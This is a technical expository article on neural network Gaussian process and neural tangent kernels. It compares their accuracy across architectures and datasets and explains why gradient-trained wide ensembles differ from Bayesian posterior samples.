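Rounding errors can also distort the comparison. Single-precision numbers have a relative error of about 10⁻⁷. In an m × m matrix with entries of order one, these errors behave like a random matrix whose eigenvalues reach about √(2m) times the error of one entry, which is 4 × 10⁻⁵ for 50,000 images. Kernel eigenvalues smaller than this cannot be computed reliably, and the computed matrix can have negative eigenvalues. The smallest eigenvalues of pooled kernels fall below the rounding error at about 10,000 images. In double precision the error for 50,000 images is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴, and Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues estimate that it would not matter until about 10¹⁰ images.

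A larger ε makes the computation stable again but discards the information in the small eigenvalues. K has smaller eigenvalues than Θ in the corresponding directions, so it can lose more information at low precision. An influential 2019 study of the convolutional NTK by Arora and colleagues used a fixed regulariser of 5 × 10⁻⁵, about the size of the single-precision noise.

### Architecture matters more than the choice of kernel

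Without preprocessing, switching from the NNGP kernel K to the NTK Θ changed the accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. Replacing the fully connected network with the flattened convolutional one added about 8 points, and pooling added another 10 or 11. Whitening the images raised the accuracy of the pooled kernels by about 6 points.

In *Neural Tangents*, Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2019) found the same ordering with different architectures. Their software library computes a network's two infinite-width kernels by replacing each layer with the corresponding operation on K and Θ. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network did worst under both kernels, a convolutional network without pooling did better, and a wide residual network did best. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training images. They chose each network's depth by maximising the marginal likelihood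 on the training set.

A convolutional kernel by Shankar and colleagues has the highest accuracy, 89.8%, among the fixed-kernel results that Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues list. It doesn't correspond to any finite network, so it has no NTK. This accuracy is somewhat optimistic because Shankar and colleagues tuned the kernel on the CIFAR-10 test set.

Xiao and Pennington connect the ranking of architectures to symmetry. An architecture does worse on images the more its predictions are unaffected by changes that destroy an image. The predictions of fully connected kernels don't change when the whole pixel vector is rotated, which is far too much symmetry for photographs. The flattened convolutional kernel has less symmetry, but its predictions still don't change when a different random rotation is applied to the three colour values of each pixel, although this makes the image hard to recognise.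 For the pooled kernel, the rotation has to be the same at every pixel, which only shifts the colours and leaves the objects recognisable.

### Why convolution needs pooling at infinite width

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position of the image. This weight sharing is widely thought to be a main reason why convolutional networks work well on images, since a filter that detects an edge in one corner detects it everywhere. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) showed that, without pooling, an infinitely wide convolutional network has the same NNGP kernel as a locally connected network, which has the same pattern of connections but separate weights at every position.

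To see why, let C(α, α′) be the covariance between a hidden activation at position α of image x and the same channel's activation at position α′ of image x′. With d positions and leaving out constants, the two ways of forming the output give

K_flat(x, x′) = (1/d) Σ_α C(α, α)  and  K_pool(x, x′) = (1/d²) Σ_α Σ_α′ C(α, α′).

The flattened network has an independent output weight for each position, so the terms with α ≠ α′ average to zero, as the terms with i ≠ j did in the derivation for the fully connected network. Only covariances between matching positions remain. In the layers below, a convolution computes the new C(α, α′) from the old values at (α + β, α′ + β), where β runs over the positions in the filter. Both positions shift by the same β, so covariances between matching positions depend only on earlier covariances between matching positions. Weight sharing affects only the covariances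 between different positions, which are zero in a locally connected network, so it does not change the flattened kernel.

For example, consider images with two positions, each either blank or containing a patch p of length 1. The network has a single convolutional layer whose filter covers one position, with φ(u) = √2 ReLU(u) and no biases. Image x has the patch on the left and image x′ has it on the right. The covariance C is 1 between two patches and 0 if either position is blank. Then K_flat(x, x) = 1/2 and K_flat(x, x′) = 0, whereas K_pool is 1/4 in both cases. After training on x with label 1, the pooled kernel predicts 1 for x′, but the flattened kernel predicts 0 because it needs separate training examples for each position of the patch.

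The NTK behaves the same way. Training the filter changes the output through products of the output weights at two positions, a_{iα} a_{iα′}, averaged over the channels i. These weights are independent with mean zero, so for two different positions the average vanishes at infinite width. In a finite network with n channels, the average is of order 1/√n, and gradient descent can make it larger.

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues tested this by shifting the test images. As the shift grew, a wide flattened convolutional network lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected network. A narrower flattened convolutional network, with 128 channels instead of 512 and with weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights), lost accuracy much more slowly. Weight sharing without pooling is therefore useful only in networks far from the infinite-width limit.

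### Attention kernels on images and text

Attention layers are the central component of modern language models. For each position in the input, such as a word in a sentence, an attention layer computes a weighted average over all positions, weighting each one by how well its "key" matches the current position's "query". Hron, Bahri and colleagues (*Infinite attention*, 2020) derived both kernels for networks with these layers.

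The usual central limit argument fails for a single attention layer. The matrix of attention weights has one row and one column per position, so it does not grow with the width of the network and remains random in the limit. Every output neuron uses this same matrix, so the outputs stay dependent on one another and their distribution is a mixture of Gaussians. Practical networks run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and Hron and colleagues proved that the output becomes a Gaussian process when the number of heads also goes to infinity.

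Their tests on CIFAR-10 used 50,000 training images and eight-layer convolutional networks, with different layers before the output.

| Layer before the output | K | Θ |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening | 65.5 | 66.3 |
| Global average pooling | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| Local average pooling | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| Attention with positional information | 80.6 | 79.9 |
| Attention with a skip connection | 80.7 | 80.1 |

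For both K and Θ, the best attention kernels were about 3 points better than global pooling and slightly better than local pooling. K was ahead of Θ by 0.5 to 0.7 points in every row except the one for flattening. Attention kernels did significantly worse without positional information, which makes nearby pixels more similar to each other.

They also tested the kernels on language. The IMDb dataset contains film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and each word enters the kernel as a vector from GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. With 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, a network with only pooling and an output layer reached 85.0% accuracy. The two kernels are identical for this network because it has only one layer to train. Adding fully connected layers gave 85.8% for both K and Θ, and adding attention gave 86.1% for both. These results are well below the 97.4%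 reached by the best systems of the time.

Architecture had little influence there because the word vectors already contained most of the useful information. It mattered much more with shorter vectors from a smaller body of text and only 3,200 training reviews. Fully connected layers reached 74.4% with K and 74.9% with Θ, while attention reached 80.9% and 81.1%. The test set had 1,600 reviews, so each figure has a sampling error of about 1 point, which is too large to tell which kernel is better.

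### Tabular data and standard kernels

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues compared fully connected kernels over many depths and variances on the UCI regression datasets, which are small tables of measurements such as the strength of concrete. The NNGP kernel K often had the lower error, but less consistently than on images.

An ordinary kernel can outperform both kernels on data of this kind. *Correspondence of NNGP Kernel and the Matern Kernel* (2024) compares K with Matérn kernels, a standard choice in spatial statistics, on two simulated benchmark functions and a set of satellite measurements. With each kernel at its best settings, the Matérn kernel of order 3/2 had a lower error than K on the simulated functions (0.026 against 0.054 and 1.29 against 1.52) but a higher error on the satellite data (4.89 against 4.29). Another Matérn variant had a lower error than both on all three datasets.

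For ReLU networks, K and the Matérn kernel of order 3/2 have the same RKHS on the sphere. One likely reason for the remaining difference is that a Matérn kernel has a length scale that can be adjusted to the data, whereas the only adjustable parameters of K are the depth and the initialisation variances, which control its shape less directly.

### What the kernels cost to compute

For a fully connected network, the recursion handles one number per pair of images in every layer. A flattened convolutional kernel tracks d covariances per pair, where d is the number of pixels, and a pooled one tracks all d². For CIFAR-10, d is 1,024, so pooling takes about a thousand times as much work as flattening. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues report that the pooled kernels for the whole dataset typically took around 1,200 GPU hours in double precision. The kernel matrix for the 50,000 training images takes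 up only 20 gigabytes in double precision, and solving the linear system takes little compute compared with calculating the entries.

The NNGP kernel K needs about half the memory and computation of the NTK Θ. The recursion for Θ uses K at every layer, so computing Θ also produces K. Given K's lower requirements and the two kernels' accuracies, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues recommend starting with the NNGP when predictive performance is the goal.

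When the exact pooled kernel takes too much compute or memory, one can estimate K by averaging products of activations over many random finite networks. With M networks of n channels each, the estimate's variance is proportional to 1/(Mn), according to Novak and colleagues. The estimate requires storing about m² + n² + nd numbers instead of m²d², where m is the number of images.

Data augmentation is hard to use with kernel methods because fifty augmented copies of the training set would need 2,500 times as many kernel matrix entries. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues instead solved a separate regression for each copy and averaged the predictions, which needs only 50 times as many. This ignores similarities between images in different copies, but it still gave the highest kernel accuracy for each of the three architectures.

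### Kernels against finite networks

The same study trained finite networks with the same architectures, using 2,048 neurons per layer in the fully connected network and 512 channels in the convolutional ones. The baseline used gradient descent on small batches with a small learning rate and no regularisation, as close to the conditions of the linearisation theorem as was practical. The table shows test accuracies for networks in the NTK parametrisation, rounded to whole percentages.

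| Method | Fully connected | Convolutional, flattened | Convolutional, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with K | 59 | 67 | 78 |
| Regression with Θ | 58 | 67 | 77 |
| One network, baseline training | 46 | 61 | 81 |
| Ensemble of 64 baseline networks | 58 | 71 | 85 |
| One network with weight decay, large learning rate and early stopping | 55 | 77 | 82 |
| The same, with data augmentation | 69 | 86 | 87 |
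| Regression with K, whitening and augmentation | 62 | 73 | 85 |

Baseline networks were less accurate than the kernels, by 12 points for the fully connected architecture and 6 for the flattened one. Most of the gap for the fully connected network is due to the random initial function, which a trained network partly keeps and kernel regression averages out. Averaging 64 networks removed most of the randomness and closed the gap. Subtracting each network's initial output from its final output also removes some of the randomness, and raised the accuracy of a single fully connected network from 46% to 52%.

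An ensemble of flattened convolutional networks, by contrast, was 4 points more accurate than the kernels. An ensemble of linearised networks, which cannot change their features, reached only 65%, so the advantage must come from the part of training that the linearisation leaves out. Pooled networks were 3 to 4 points more accurate than their kernels even without an ensemble.

Weight decay alone generally raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points. It had its largest effect when combined with early stopping, raising the flattened network from 61% to 76%, well above both kernels. Increasing the learning rate past the point where a wide network stops following its linearisation added about 2 more points for the fully connected and pooled networks in the NTK parametrisation, and 5 for the flattened network in the usual parametrisation.

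Kernel regression with a fixed kernel does not explain why weight decay helps. Its regularisation constant ε corresponds to a penalty on the distance between the weights and their initial values. Weight decay instead penalises their distance from zero, which pulls the network away from its initialisation, so the kernel no longer stays fixed. When Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues penalised the distance from the initial weights, accuracy did not improve.

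Novak and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with K. Their flattened convolutional Gaussian process beat networks trained by gradient descent with a small learning rate until they fitted every training image. Networks trained with a large learning rate, or stopped before they fitted all the labels, beat the Gaussian process. This did not happen with fully connected or locally connected networks. With pooling, their best network reached 85% accuracy and the corresponding Gaussian process reached 77%.

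Data augmentation changes the ranking again, putting single finite networks ahead of the best kernels for all three architectures. They led by 7 points for the fully connected architecture, 12 for the flattened one and only 2 for the pooled one. Finite networks gain more from augmentation in part because they can adapt their hidden features to the data.

### Does Θ follow a trained network when the depth changes?

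Accuracy on one dataset only indirectly tests whether kernel regression with Θ predicts what a trained network does. Liu and colleagues report a more direct test on simulated data in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*. They drew 1,000 random inputs in 15 dimensions, scaled each to length 1, and generated the targets from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the NTK of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. They used two thirds of the points for training and compared the kernels with networks of 10,000 neurons per layer. The table gives the root-mean-square test error over 50 repetitions.

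| Method | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Regression with Θ | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Regression with K | 0.063 | 0.064 |

A Laplace kernel had an error of 0.104. Liu and colleagues conclude that the networks were three times less accurate than Θ predicts, and that a second hidden layer reduced the networks' error by 7% but barely changed the error of Θ. They also object that K, which describes untrained networks, should not be able to match Θ. They therefore doubt that the theory holds in practice.

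The gap is a real discrepancy, but it probably comes from short training rather than from the infinite-width limit itself. A single trained network retains some of its random initial function, which adds to its error. Because Θ − K is positive semidefinite, this leftover part adds at most as much mean squared error as the regression with Θ has. An infinitely wide, fully trained network would therefore have an error of at most √2 × 0.063, or 0.089, which is well below the observed 0.207. Liu and colleagues used a small learning rate for a fixed 3,000 passes through the data, instead of training until the error on the training set had vanished. Stopping early leaves out the components of the target with small eigenvalues, which are fitted last.

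The comparison between depths has a similar problem. The network with two hidden layers trained for 6,000 passes, twice as many as the shallower one, so its lower error may not be due to depth. Θ hardly changes with depth, as the theory predicts, because additional ReLU layers leave the RKHS the same. Regression with K does learn from the labels, since it is equivalent to training the output weights.

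In 15 dimensions there are 119 harmonics of degree 2 and 665 of degree 3, so regression on about 670 training points can resolve the quadratic part of the target but only some of the cubic part. K and Θ have similar eigenvalues at these low degrees, which is consistent with their almost identical errors. In this experiment, the choice between the kernels made little difference, even though the targets came from one of them.

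### Kernels from trained networks in physics and materials science

Two studies from late 2026 take the empirical NTK of a finite network at initialisation and again after training, and use each kernel for regression on the same data.

*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) compares a neural network with kernel regression for predicting the critical temperatures of materials. On the first of its error measures, the network was off by 2.11 kelvin. Kernel regression was off by 2.24 kelvin with the trained network's NTK and by 21.7 kelvin with the NTK at initialisation, so the initial kernel was nearly useless for this task.

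Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026), in *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, studied the distribution of quarks inside the proton. They simulated 248 measurements from a known distribution, with realistic correlated errors, and tried to recover that distribution. The NTK at initialisation gave a curve that was much too low and missed the peak. The NTK taken after 100 passes of training recovered most of the shape, and 4,900 more passes improved the fit only slightly.

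Part of the improvement comes from the mean of each Gaussian process rather than its kernel. Elmer and colleagues set this mean to the network's output at the same stage of training, so the later versions start from a function that already fits the data. Their best reconstruction used a standard squared-exponential kernel multiplied by a factor that determines how the distribution behaves at its two ends. Without that factor, none of the standard kernels they tried fully recovered the peak.

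## Is a trained wide network a sample from a Bayesian posterior?

A common way to measure a network's uncertainty is to train several copies from different random initialisations and see how much their predictions vary. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) note in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* that these deep ensembles have given better uncertainty estimates than existing Bayesian neural networks, and that Wilson and Izmailov explain this by arguing that an ensemble approximates the Bayesian posterior. At infinite width, a short argument seems to show that each trained network is an exact sample from it:

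1. An untrained wide network is a draw from a Gaussian process with covariance K.
2. Gradient descent makes the network fit the training labels, which conditions this draw on the data.
3. A trained network is therefore a draw from the posterior.

In the infinite-width limit, an untrained network is a sample from a Gaussian process under mild conditions. Training only the last layer by gradient descent turns it into a sample from the Bayesian posterior, but for nearly all architectures, training all the layers does not.

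### Training only the last layer

There is a simple way to turn a draw from a Gaussian process prior into a draw from its posterior. Take a random function f₀ with covariance K and add a correction that makes it fit the labels:

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀).

Inside the bracket, f₀ is the vector of initial values on the training inputs. The initial function contributes r(x) = f₀(x) − K(x)ᵀK⁻¹f₀ to f. The covariance of r(x) with the vector f₀ is K(x)ᵀ − K(x)ᵀK⁻¹K = 0, so the two are independent, and conditioning on the function's values at the training inputs would not change the distribution of r. Adding r to the posterior mean K(x)ᵀK⁻¹y therefore gives a posterior draw, with covariance K(x, x′) − K(x)ᵀK⁻¹K(x′).

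Training only the output weights by gradient descent gives exactly this f, because the kernel is then K. Lee, Xiao and colleagues call this an example of "sample-then-optimize", a method that Matthews and others had proposed for Bayesian linear models. Bobby He and colleagues trace related ideas to Hoffman and Ribak's work on random fields in astrophysics.

In the running example, with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and one training input x₁ labelled 1, the networks predict 0.609 on average at an input 60 degrees away. The variance of their predictions there is 1 − 0.609² = 0.629. Exact Bayesian inference with K gives the same mean and variance.

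The match requires training to converge. At time t = 0.69, half of the error at x₁ is gone and the mean prediction is 0.304. Bayesian inference with label noise of variance 1 gives the same mean, but its posterior variance is 0.815, compared with 0.722 for the partly trained networks. *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle, 2022) describes the network during training as an interpolation between the prior and the posterior. In this example, none of the intermediate distributions is the posterior for any level of label noise.

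### Training all the layers

When gradient descent trains every weight, the correction uses Θ instead of K:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹(y − f₀).

The initial function still has covariance K, since the choice of which layers to train has no effect on an untrained network. The mean over initialisations is Θ(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹y, as before. The random part is now r(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹f₀, and multiplying out its covariance gives

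Σ(x, x′) = K(x, x′) − Θ(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹K(x′) − K(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹Θ(x′) + Θ(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹KΘ⁻¹Θ(x′).

Lee, Xiao and colleagues derived this formula for the distribution of a trained ensemble. They also derived a version for any training time t, which replaces Θ⁻¹ with Θ⁻¹(I − e^(−Θt)). In their simulations, the formula accurately described how predictions varied across ensembles of finite networks.

The random part r(x) is no longer independent of the initial values on the training inputs. In the example, its covariance with f₀(x₁) is 0.609 − 0.471 = 0.138. A network that started one unit too high at x₁ ends up 0.138 too high, on average, at the input 60 degrees away, even though it now fits the label at x₁ exactly. A posterior draw does not depend on the initial value at x₁ in this way. This dependence adds 0.138² = 0.019 to the variance, so the trained ensemble has a variance of 0.648 instead of the posterior's 0.629.

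Training can even increase the variance. Suppose the two inputs are 120 degrees apart, where K is 0.109 and Θ is −0.058. Networks that start high at x₁ also tend to start high at x, but training that lowers their output at x₁ slightly raises their output at x. The variance at x goes from 1 before training to 1.007 after. Conditioning a Gaussian process on data never increases its variance, so gradient descent on all the layers is not equivalent to conditioning the initial distribution on the data.

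### Whether another prior could work

For any one training set, some other Gaussian process prior does have the trained ensemble as its posterior. The prior's covariance is Σ(x, x′) + g(x)ᵀMg(x′), where g(x) = Θ⁻¹Θ(x) and M is any positive definite matrix. But this covariance depends on the training inputs, so it does not describe a belief someone could have held before seeing them.

A genuine prior has to be the same for every training set. Suppose its covariance is k. With a single training input x₁, matching the mean prediction requires

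k(x, x₁)/k(x₁, x₁) = Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁).

Since k is symmetric, it must then equal cΘ for some constant c, wherever Θ is not zero. The variances must also match, which in the example requires c = 0.417 for inputs 60 degrees apart and c = 0.474 for perpendicular inputs, so no single constant works. Lee, Xiao and colleagues conclude that gradient descent on all the layers does not produce posterior samples from any probabilistic model.

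Their result is about full-batch gradient descent at infinite width. Arguments that ordinary stochastic gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian sampler in finite networks rest on different evidence.

### The exception for deep linear networks

In deep linear networks without biases, Θ is a constant multiple of K, so training all the layers makes the same correction as training only the last one. The fully trained network is then a draw from the NNGP posterior, an exception that Lee, Xiao and colleagues point out. For inputs of length 1 and weights of variance 1, such a network with l hidden layers has K = ρ and Θ = (l + 1)ρ. After training on one example labelled 1, the prediction at ρ = 0.5 has mean 0.5 and variance 0.75, whichever layers gradient descent trains.

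This exception has little practical use, because these networks compute only linear functions of the input. Their posterior is the Bayesian linear regression posterior, which can be computed without a neural network. Adding biases breaks the proportionality, because the ratio of Θ to K is then different for the constant and linear parts.

### Two meanings of "NTK-GP"

Lee, Xiao and colleagues use "NTK-GP" for the trained-ensemble distribution. Bobby He and colleagues use "NTKGP" for the NTK posterior, the posterior of a Gaussian process whose prior covariance is Θ. They prefer this because people in machine learning associate Gaussian processes with probabilistic inference, and the trained-ensemble distribution generally has no connection to it.

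The two distributions have the same mean but different covariances. The table gives their values in the example for a test input at 60 degrees from the single training input, which has a noise-free label of 1.

| Distribution | Variance before training | Mean | Variance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGP posterior, or networks with only the last layer trained | 1 | 0.471 + 0.138 = 0.609 | 0.629 |
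| Trained ensemble, all layers | 1 | 0.471 | 0.648 |
| NTK posterior | 2 | 0.471 | 1.556 |

For the NTK posterior, "before training" means the prior variance Θ(x, x) = 2, and the posterior variance is 2 − 0.942²/2. If the prior covariance is Θ, gradient descent therefore gives the correct posterior mean but less than half the correct posterior variance.

He and colleagues prove that this order holds in general when the labels have no noise. The covariance of the NTK posterior minus that of the trained ensemble is positive semidefinite, and so is the covariance of the trained ensemble minus that of the NNGP posterior. The variance of any single prediction or weighted combination of predictions therefore follows the same order, for every architecture with these limits and every training set.

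### The missing variance

The large gap between the trained ensemble and the NTK posterior comes from the hidden weights. In the example network, the linearised output has one term for the output weights a and one for the hidden weights w:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇ₐf₀(x)·(a − a₀) + ∇_w f₀(x)·(w − w₀).

The output is linear in a, so f₀(x) equals ∇ₐf₀(x)·a₀, and the first two terms combine into ∇ₐf₀(x)·a. The entries of a start at random values, which give the initial function its covariance K. The hidden weights' term starts at zero in every network, so it adds no variance. The hidden weights are also random at initialisation, but in the linearised network they only determine the features, whose inner products at infinite width are the same for every initialisation.

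A Bayesian linear model with the same features would put a Gaussian prior on all the coefficients. The hidden weights' coefficients would add Θ − K to the prior covariance, which in the example means an extra variance of 1 at every input. Gradient descent uses the hidden weights to fit the labels as if they contributed this prior variance, but the ensemble's outputs at initialization don't include it.

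### Adding a fixed random function

He and colleagues supply the missing variance by adding a fixed random function δ to each network. For each one, they draw a second, independent set of initial weights, set its output-layer parameters to zero, and call the result θ*. The function is

δ(x) = ∇f₀(x)·θ*,

where the gradient is with respect to all the parameters at the network's own initial weights. The prediction becomes f(x) + δ(x), and gradient descent trains f but leaves δ unchanged.

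The proof first holds the network's initial weights fixed. δ is then a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so it is exactly Gaussian, and its covariance is the hidden layers' part of the empirical NTK. As the width grows, this covariance converges to Θ − K regardless of the initial weights. In the limit, δ and f₀ are therefore independent, and their sum has covariance K + (Θ − K) = Θ. Since δ does not depend on the trainable weights, adding it leaves the gradients of the network's output unchanged, and the correction still uses Θ. The initial function and the correction now have the same kernel, so the argument for last-layer training applies with Θ in place of K.

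In the example, the trained networks have a variance of 0.648 without δ. The part of δ that remains after training adds 0.908, which brings the variance to 1.556, the same as the NTK posterior's.

The second set of weights has to be independent of the first. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, ∇_w f₀(x)·w₀ equals f₀(x), so reusing the initial hidden weights would double the initial function and give a covariance of 4K instead of Θ.

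If the labels have noise of variance σ², each network also trains on its own copy of the labels with fresh noise added, and the loss includes a penalty on the distance from the initial weights. Osband and colleagues had used the same two steps for linear models in reinforcement learning, but without δ, so in a wide network their method leaves out the difference between K and Θ.

Computing δ at a new input takes about as much computation as three ordinary evaluations of the network, and each ensemble member requires storing three sets of parameters instead of one. For a fixed training set, He and colleagues compute δ in a single pass over the data and store it, so training takes hardly any longer.

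### How the modified ensembles performed

In their first experiment, He and colleagues tested whether finite networks follow the theory. They fitted x sin(x) from 20 noisy points in two clusters, using ensembles of 20 networks with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. Only the modified ensemble had variances that matched those of the exact NTK posterior. Ordinary ensembles and the exact NNGP posterior had narrower uncertainty bands and were overconfident outside the clusters.

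The remaining experiments used larger datasets and test data that differed from the training data:

- On records of flight delays from 2008, they trained on the first 700,000 flights and tested on later blocks of 100,000. Ordinary ensembles were slightly better on the flights right after the training period, and the modified ones were better on flights from later in the year.
- Networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) also received images of letters (NotMNIST), for which every answer was wrong by definition. With ten networks, the modified ensembles made about 0.2% more errors on the digits. On the combined test set, among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.6, their error was over 15% lower than that of any alternative.
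- Convolutional networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs also received pictures of house numbers. The modified ensembles were among the most accurate on the photographs, but there was no clear difference between the methods in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

The regression experiment is good evidence that the construction works as the theory predicts. The classification results are weaker evidence that the NTK posterior is the right distribution, because a larger variance makes a method less confident everywhere, which helps whenever the test data are unlike the training data. He and colleagues found that the results depended on how they scaled the numerical targets for the classes. On CIFAR-10 with tuned scales, the modified ensembles had no clear advantage at recognising the house numbers as unfamiliar. When He and colleagues fixed one scale for all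 the methods, the modified ensembles were better than the other methods at this but slightly less accurate on the photographs.

A larger variance also makes the mean prediction of a small ensemble noisier. In the example, averaging five networks leaves a variance of 0.13 in the mean prediction for ordinary networks and 0.31 for modified ones. He and colleagues saw this effect in the regression experiment, where the modified method's mean was less accurate for small ensembles even though its uncertainty was already about right.

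### Label noise and the choice of prior mean

One network can replace an ensemble if you only need the mean of the NTK posterior. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization in Wide Neural Networks* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute it this way for any amount of label noise and any prior mean.

To account for noise, they minimise

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + ½β‖θ − θ₀‖²,

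where θ₀ is the vector of initial weights. A wide network trained on this loss converges to

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x)ᵀ(Θ + βI)⁻¹(y − f₀),

so the strength β of the penalty plays the role of the noise variance. In the example with β = 0.25, the mean prediction at 60 degrees falls from 0.471 to 0.942/2.25 = 0.419.

Several earlier papers, including He and colleagues', had used this penalty and assumed that a wide network still behaves like its linearisation. The existing proofs did not cover it, because they require the training error to shrink to zero, and the penalty always leaves some error. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that the gradient of the whole loss shrinks exponentially fast. The network's curvature in its weights is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, so for wide networks the penalty's constant curvature β outweighs it. This keeps the weights within a bounded distance of their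 initial values, and the network's output within order 1/√n of its linearisation, again up to logarithmic factors. With β > 0 the proof does not need the smallest eigenvalue of Θ to be positive, but it does assume that the activation function has a continuous derivative, which excludes ReLU.

The prior mean in the formula is the network's random initial function f₀, which nobody would choose as a statement of belief. To replace it with any function m, they train the shifted network

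f̃(x) = f(x) − f₀(x) + m(x).

Shifting the network's output does not change its gradients with respect to the weights, so the kernel stays the same. The trained output is m(x) + Θ(x)ᵀ(Θ + βI)⁻¹(y − m), where the last m is the vector of prior means at the training inputs. This is the posterior mean when the prior mean is m. At infinite width it does not depend on the initial weights, so one training run is enough to compute it. The shift requires storing the initial weights and evaluating the initial network alongside the trained one.

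Starting the output layer at zero gives a zero prior mean, but it also changes the kernel from the NTK to K. The hidden weights' gradients are proportional to the output weights, so they vanish at initialization. The trained network then gives the posterior mean of the NNGP.

In experiments on synthetic data and three regression benchmarks, the gap between trained networks and kernel regression shrank as the width grew. On a further benchmark, Kin8nm, a single regularised network had a root-mean-square error of 0.099, compared with 0.104 for an ensemble of five wide networks and 0.788 for a wide network without the penalty. An approximate Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel did better than all of these, at 0.075. Using a network trained on one synthetic task as the prior mean for a related task lowered the error on the new task, most clearly with 20 or fewer training points.

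None of this gives the posterior covariance. Shifted networks all converge to the same function at infinite width, so their variance is zero. Without the shift, the covariance still depends on both K and Θ, and it follows the formula for Σ with Θ + βI replacing Θ in each inverse. In the example with β = 0.25, the trained networks have variance 0.665, compared with 0.703 for the NNGP posterior with the same noise and 1.605 for the NTK posterior. Giving each network its own noisy labels, as He and colleagues do, raises the variance to 0.709, and adding δ raises it to the 1.605 of the NTK posterior.

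### Why ordinary weight decay does something else

Weight decay adds the penalty ½β‖θ‖², which in a wide network has a very different effect from penalising the distance from the initial weights.

In the example network, an output of 1 at x₁ requires ½‖θ‖² to be at least √(n/2), which is about 71 at a width of 10,000. With β = 0.25, fitting the label therefore adds at least 17.7 to the weight decay penalty but lowers the squared loss by only 0.5, so the best solution is to output zero. If the penalty is instead on the distance from the initial weights, raising the output from 0 to 1 adds only 0.06 to it, because the weights barely have to move.

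Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues note that Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari proved the corresponding result for gradient flow. With weight decay of fixed strength, the output of an infinitely wide network tends to zero at every input. Real networks use much weaker decay. With β = 0.0001, the penalty at a width of 10,000 is only 0.007, and the network can keep its fit while its weights and kernel change. Results about the distance penalty therefore do not directly apply to networks trained with weight decay.

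Mean-field variational inference, a popular way to approximate the Bayesian posterior by treating every weight as independent, fails in a similar way. Juengermann and colleagues cite a proof by Coker and colleagues that the method's mean prediction converges to zero as the network's width goes to infinity, whatever the labels are. The proof covers one smooth activation function, and experiments suggest the same for tanh and ReLU.

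### Θ as a prior covariance

He and colleagues show how to sample from the NTK posterior, but this doesn't settle whether anyone should use Θ as a prior covariance. Independent Gaussian priors on a network's weights give the prior covariance K. Training only the last layer can produce samples from the matching posterior, as can adding noise to gradient descent on all the layers.

Θ is the prior covariance of a different model, the linearised network with a Gaussian prior on how far each weight moves from its initial value. Elmer and colleagues set up their proton study this way. The model is ordinary, consistent Bayesian linear regression, but functions drawn from its prior are not the ones that randomly initialised networks compute. For ReLU networks, the functions drawn from this prior also have one fewer derivative.

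More awkwardly, Θ depends on the learning rates. Doubling the learning rate of the hidden weights in the example doubles their contribution to Θ, which changes the mean prediction at 60 degrees from 0.471 to 0.425, while K stays the same. In an extreme case described by Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, every layer in the usual parametrisation has the same learning rate, proportional to 1/n, and the first layer and the biases contribute nothing to Θ in the limit. In the linearised model, a higher learning rate for some weights is equivalent to a larger prior variance for their movement. Someone who chooses learning rates for fast training is therefore also choosing a prior, usually without asking whether the functions it favours are plausible.

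The overall scale of Θ is also hard to justify as a belief. With weight variances on the critical line and no biases, every layer of weights adds 1 to Θ(x, x) in a ReLU network, so the prior variance is 2 with one hidden layer and 11 with ten. Without label noise, this scale cancels out of the mean prediction but multiplies the posterior variance. It therefore has to be set another way, such as with the marginal likelihood or held-out data.

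The best argument for Θ is that most people train all the layers and want to know how wrong the resulting predictions could be. By the worst-case bound from Kanagawa and colleagues, the largest possible error of regression with Θ is the NTK posterior standard deviation, for noise-free targets with norm at most 1 in the RKHS of Θ. In the example this is 1.25, while the standard deviation of an ordinary ensemble, which measures only how much the predictions depend on the initial weights, is 0.80. The bound is useful only if the target has a moderate norm under Θ. The comparisons on image data, where K was usually slightly more accurate, give no reason to prefer Θ as a description of real targets.

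In practice, researchers mostly use the empirical NTK of a finite network after training. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) takes the trained network's output as the mean and computes the variance by Gaussian process regression with this kernel. *AdaptNTK* (2026) uses the same kind of variance to choose new training data for neural networks that model the forces between atoms. A Bayesian last layer takes less computation because it uses only the activations of the last hidden layer as features. For the same noise variance, its posterior variance is never larger than the full NTK's, because the full kernel adds a positive semidefinite term for the earlier layers. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison in which kernel machines with the last-layer kernel often predicted as well as those with the NTK, or better.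 That comparison covered only predictions, so it isn't evidence of which kernel gives better error bars.

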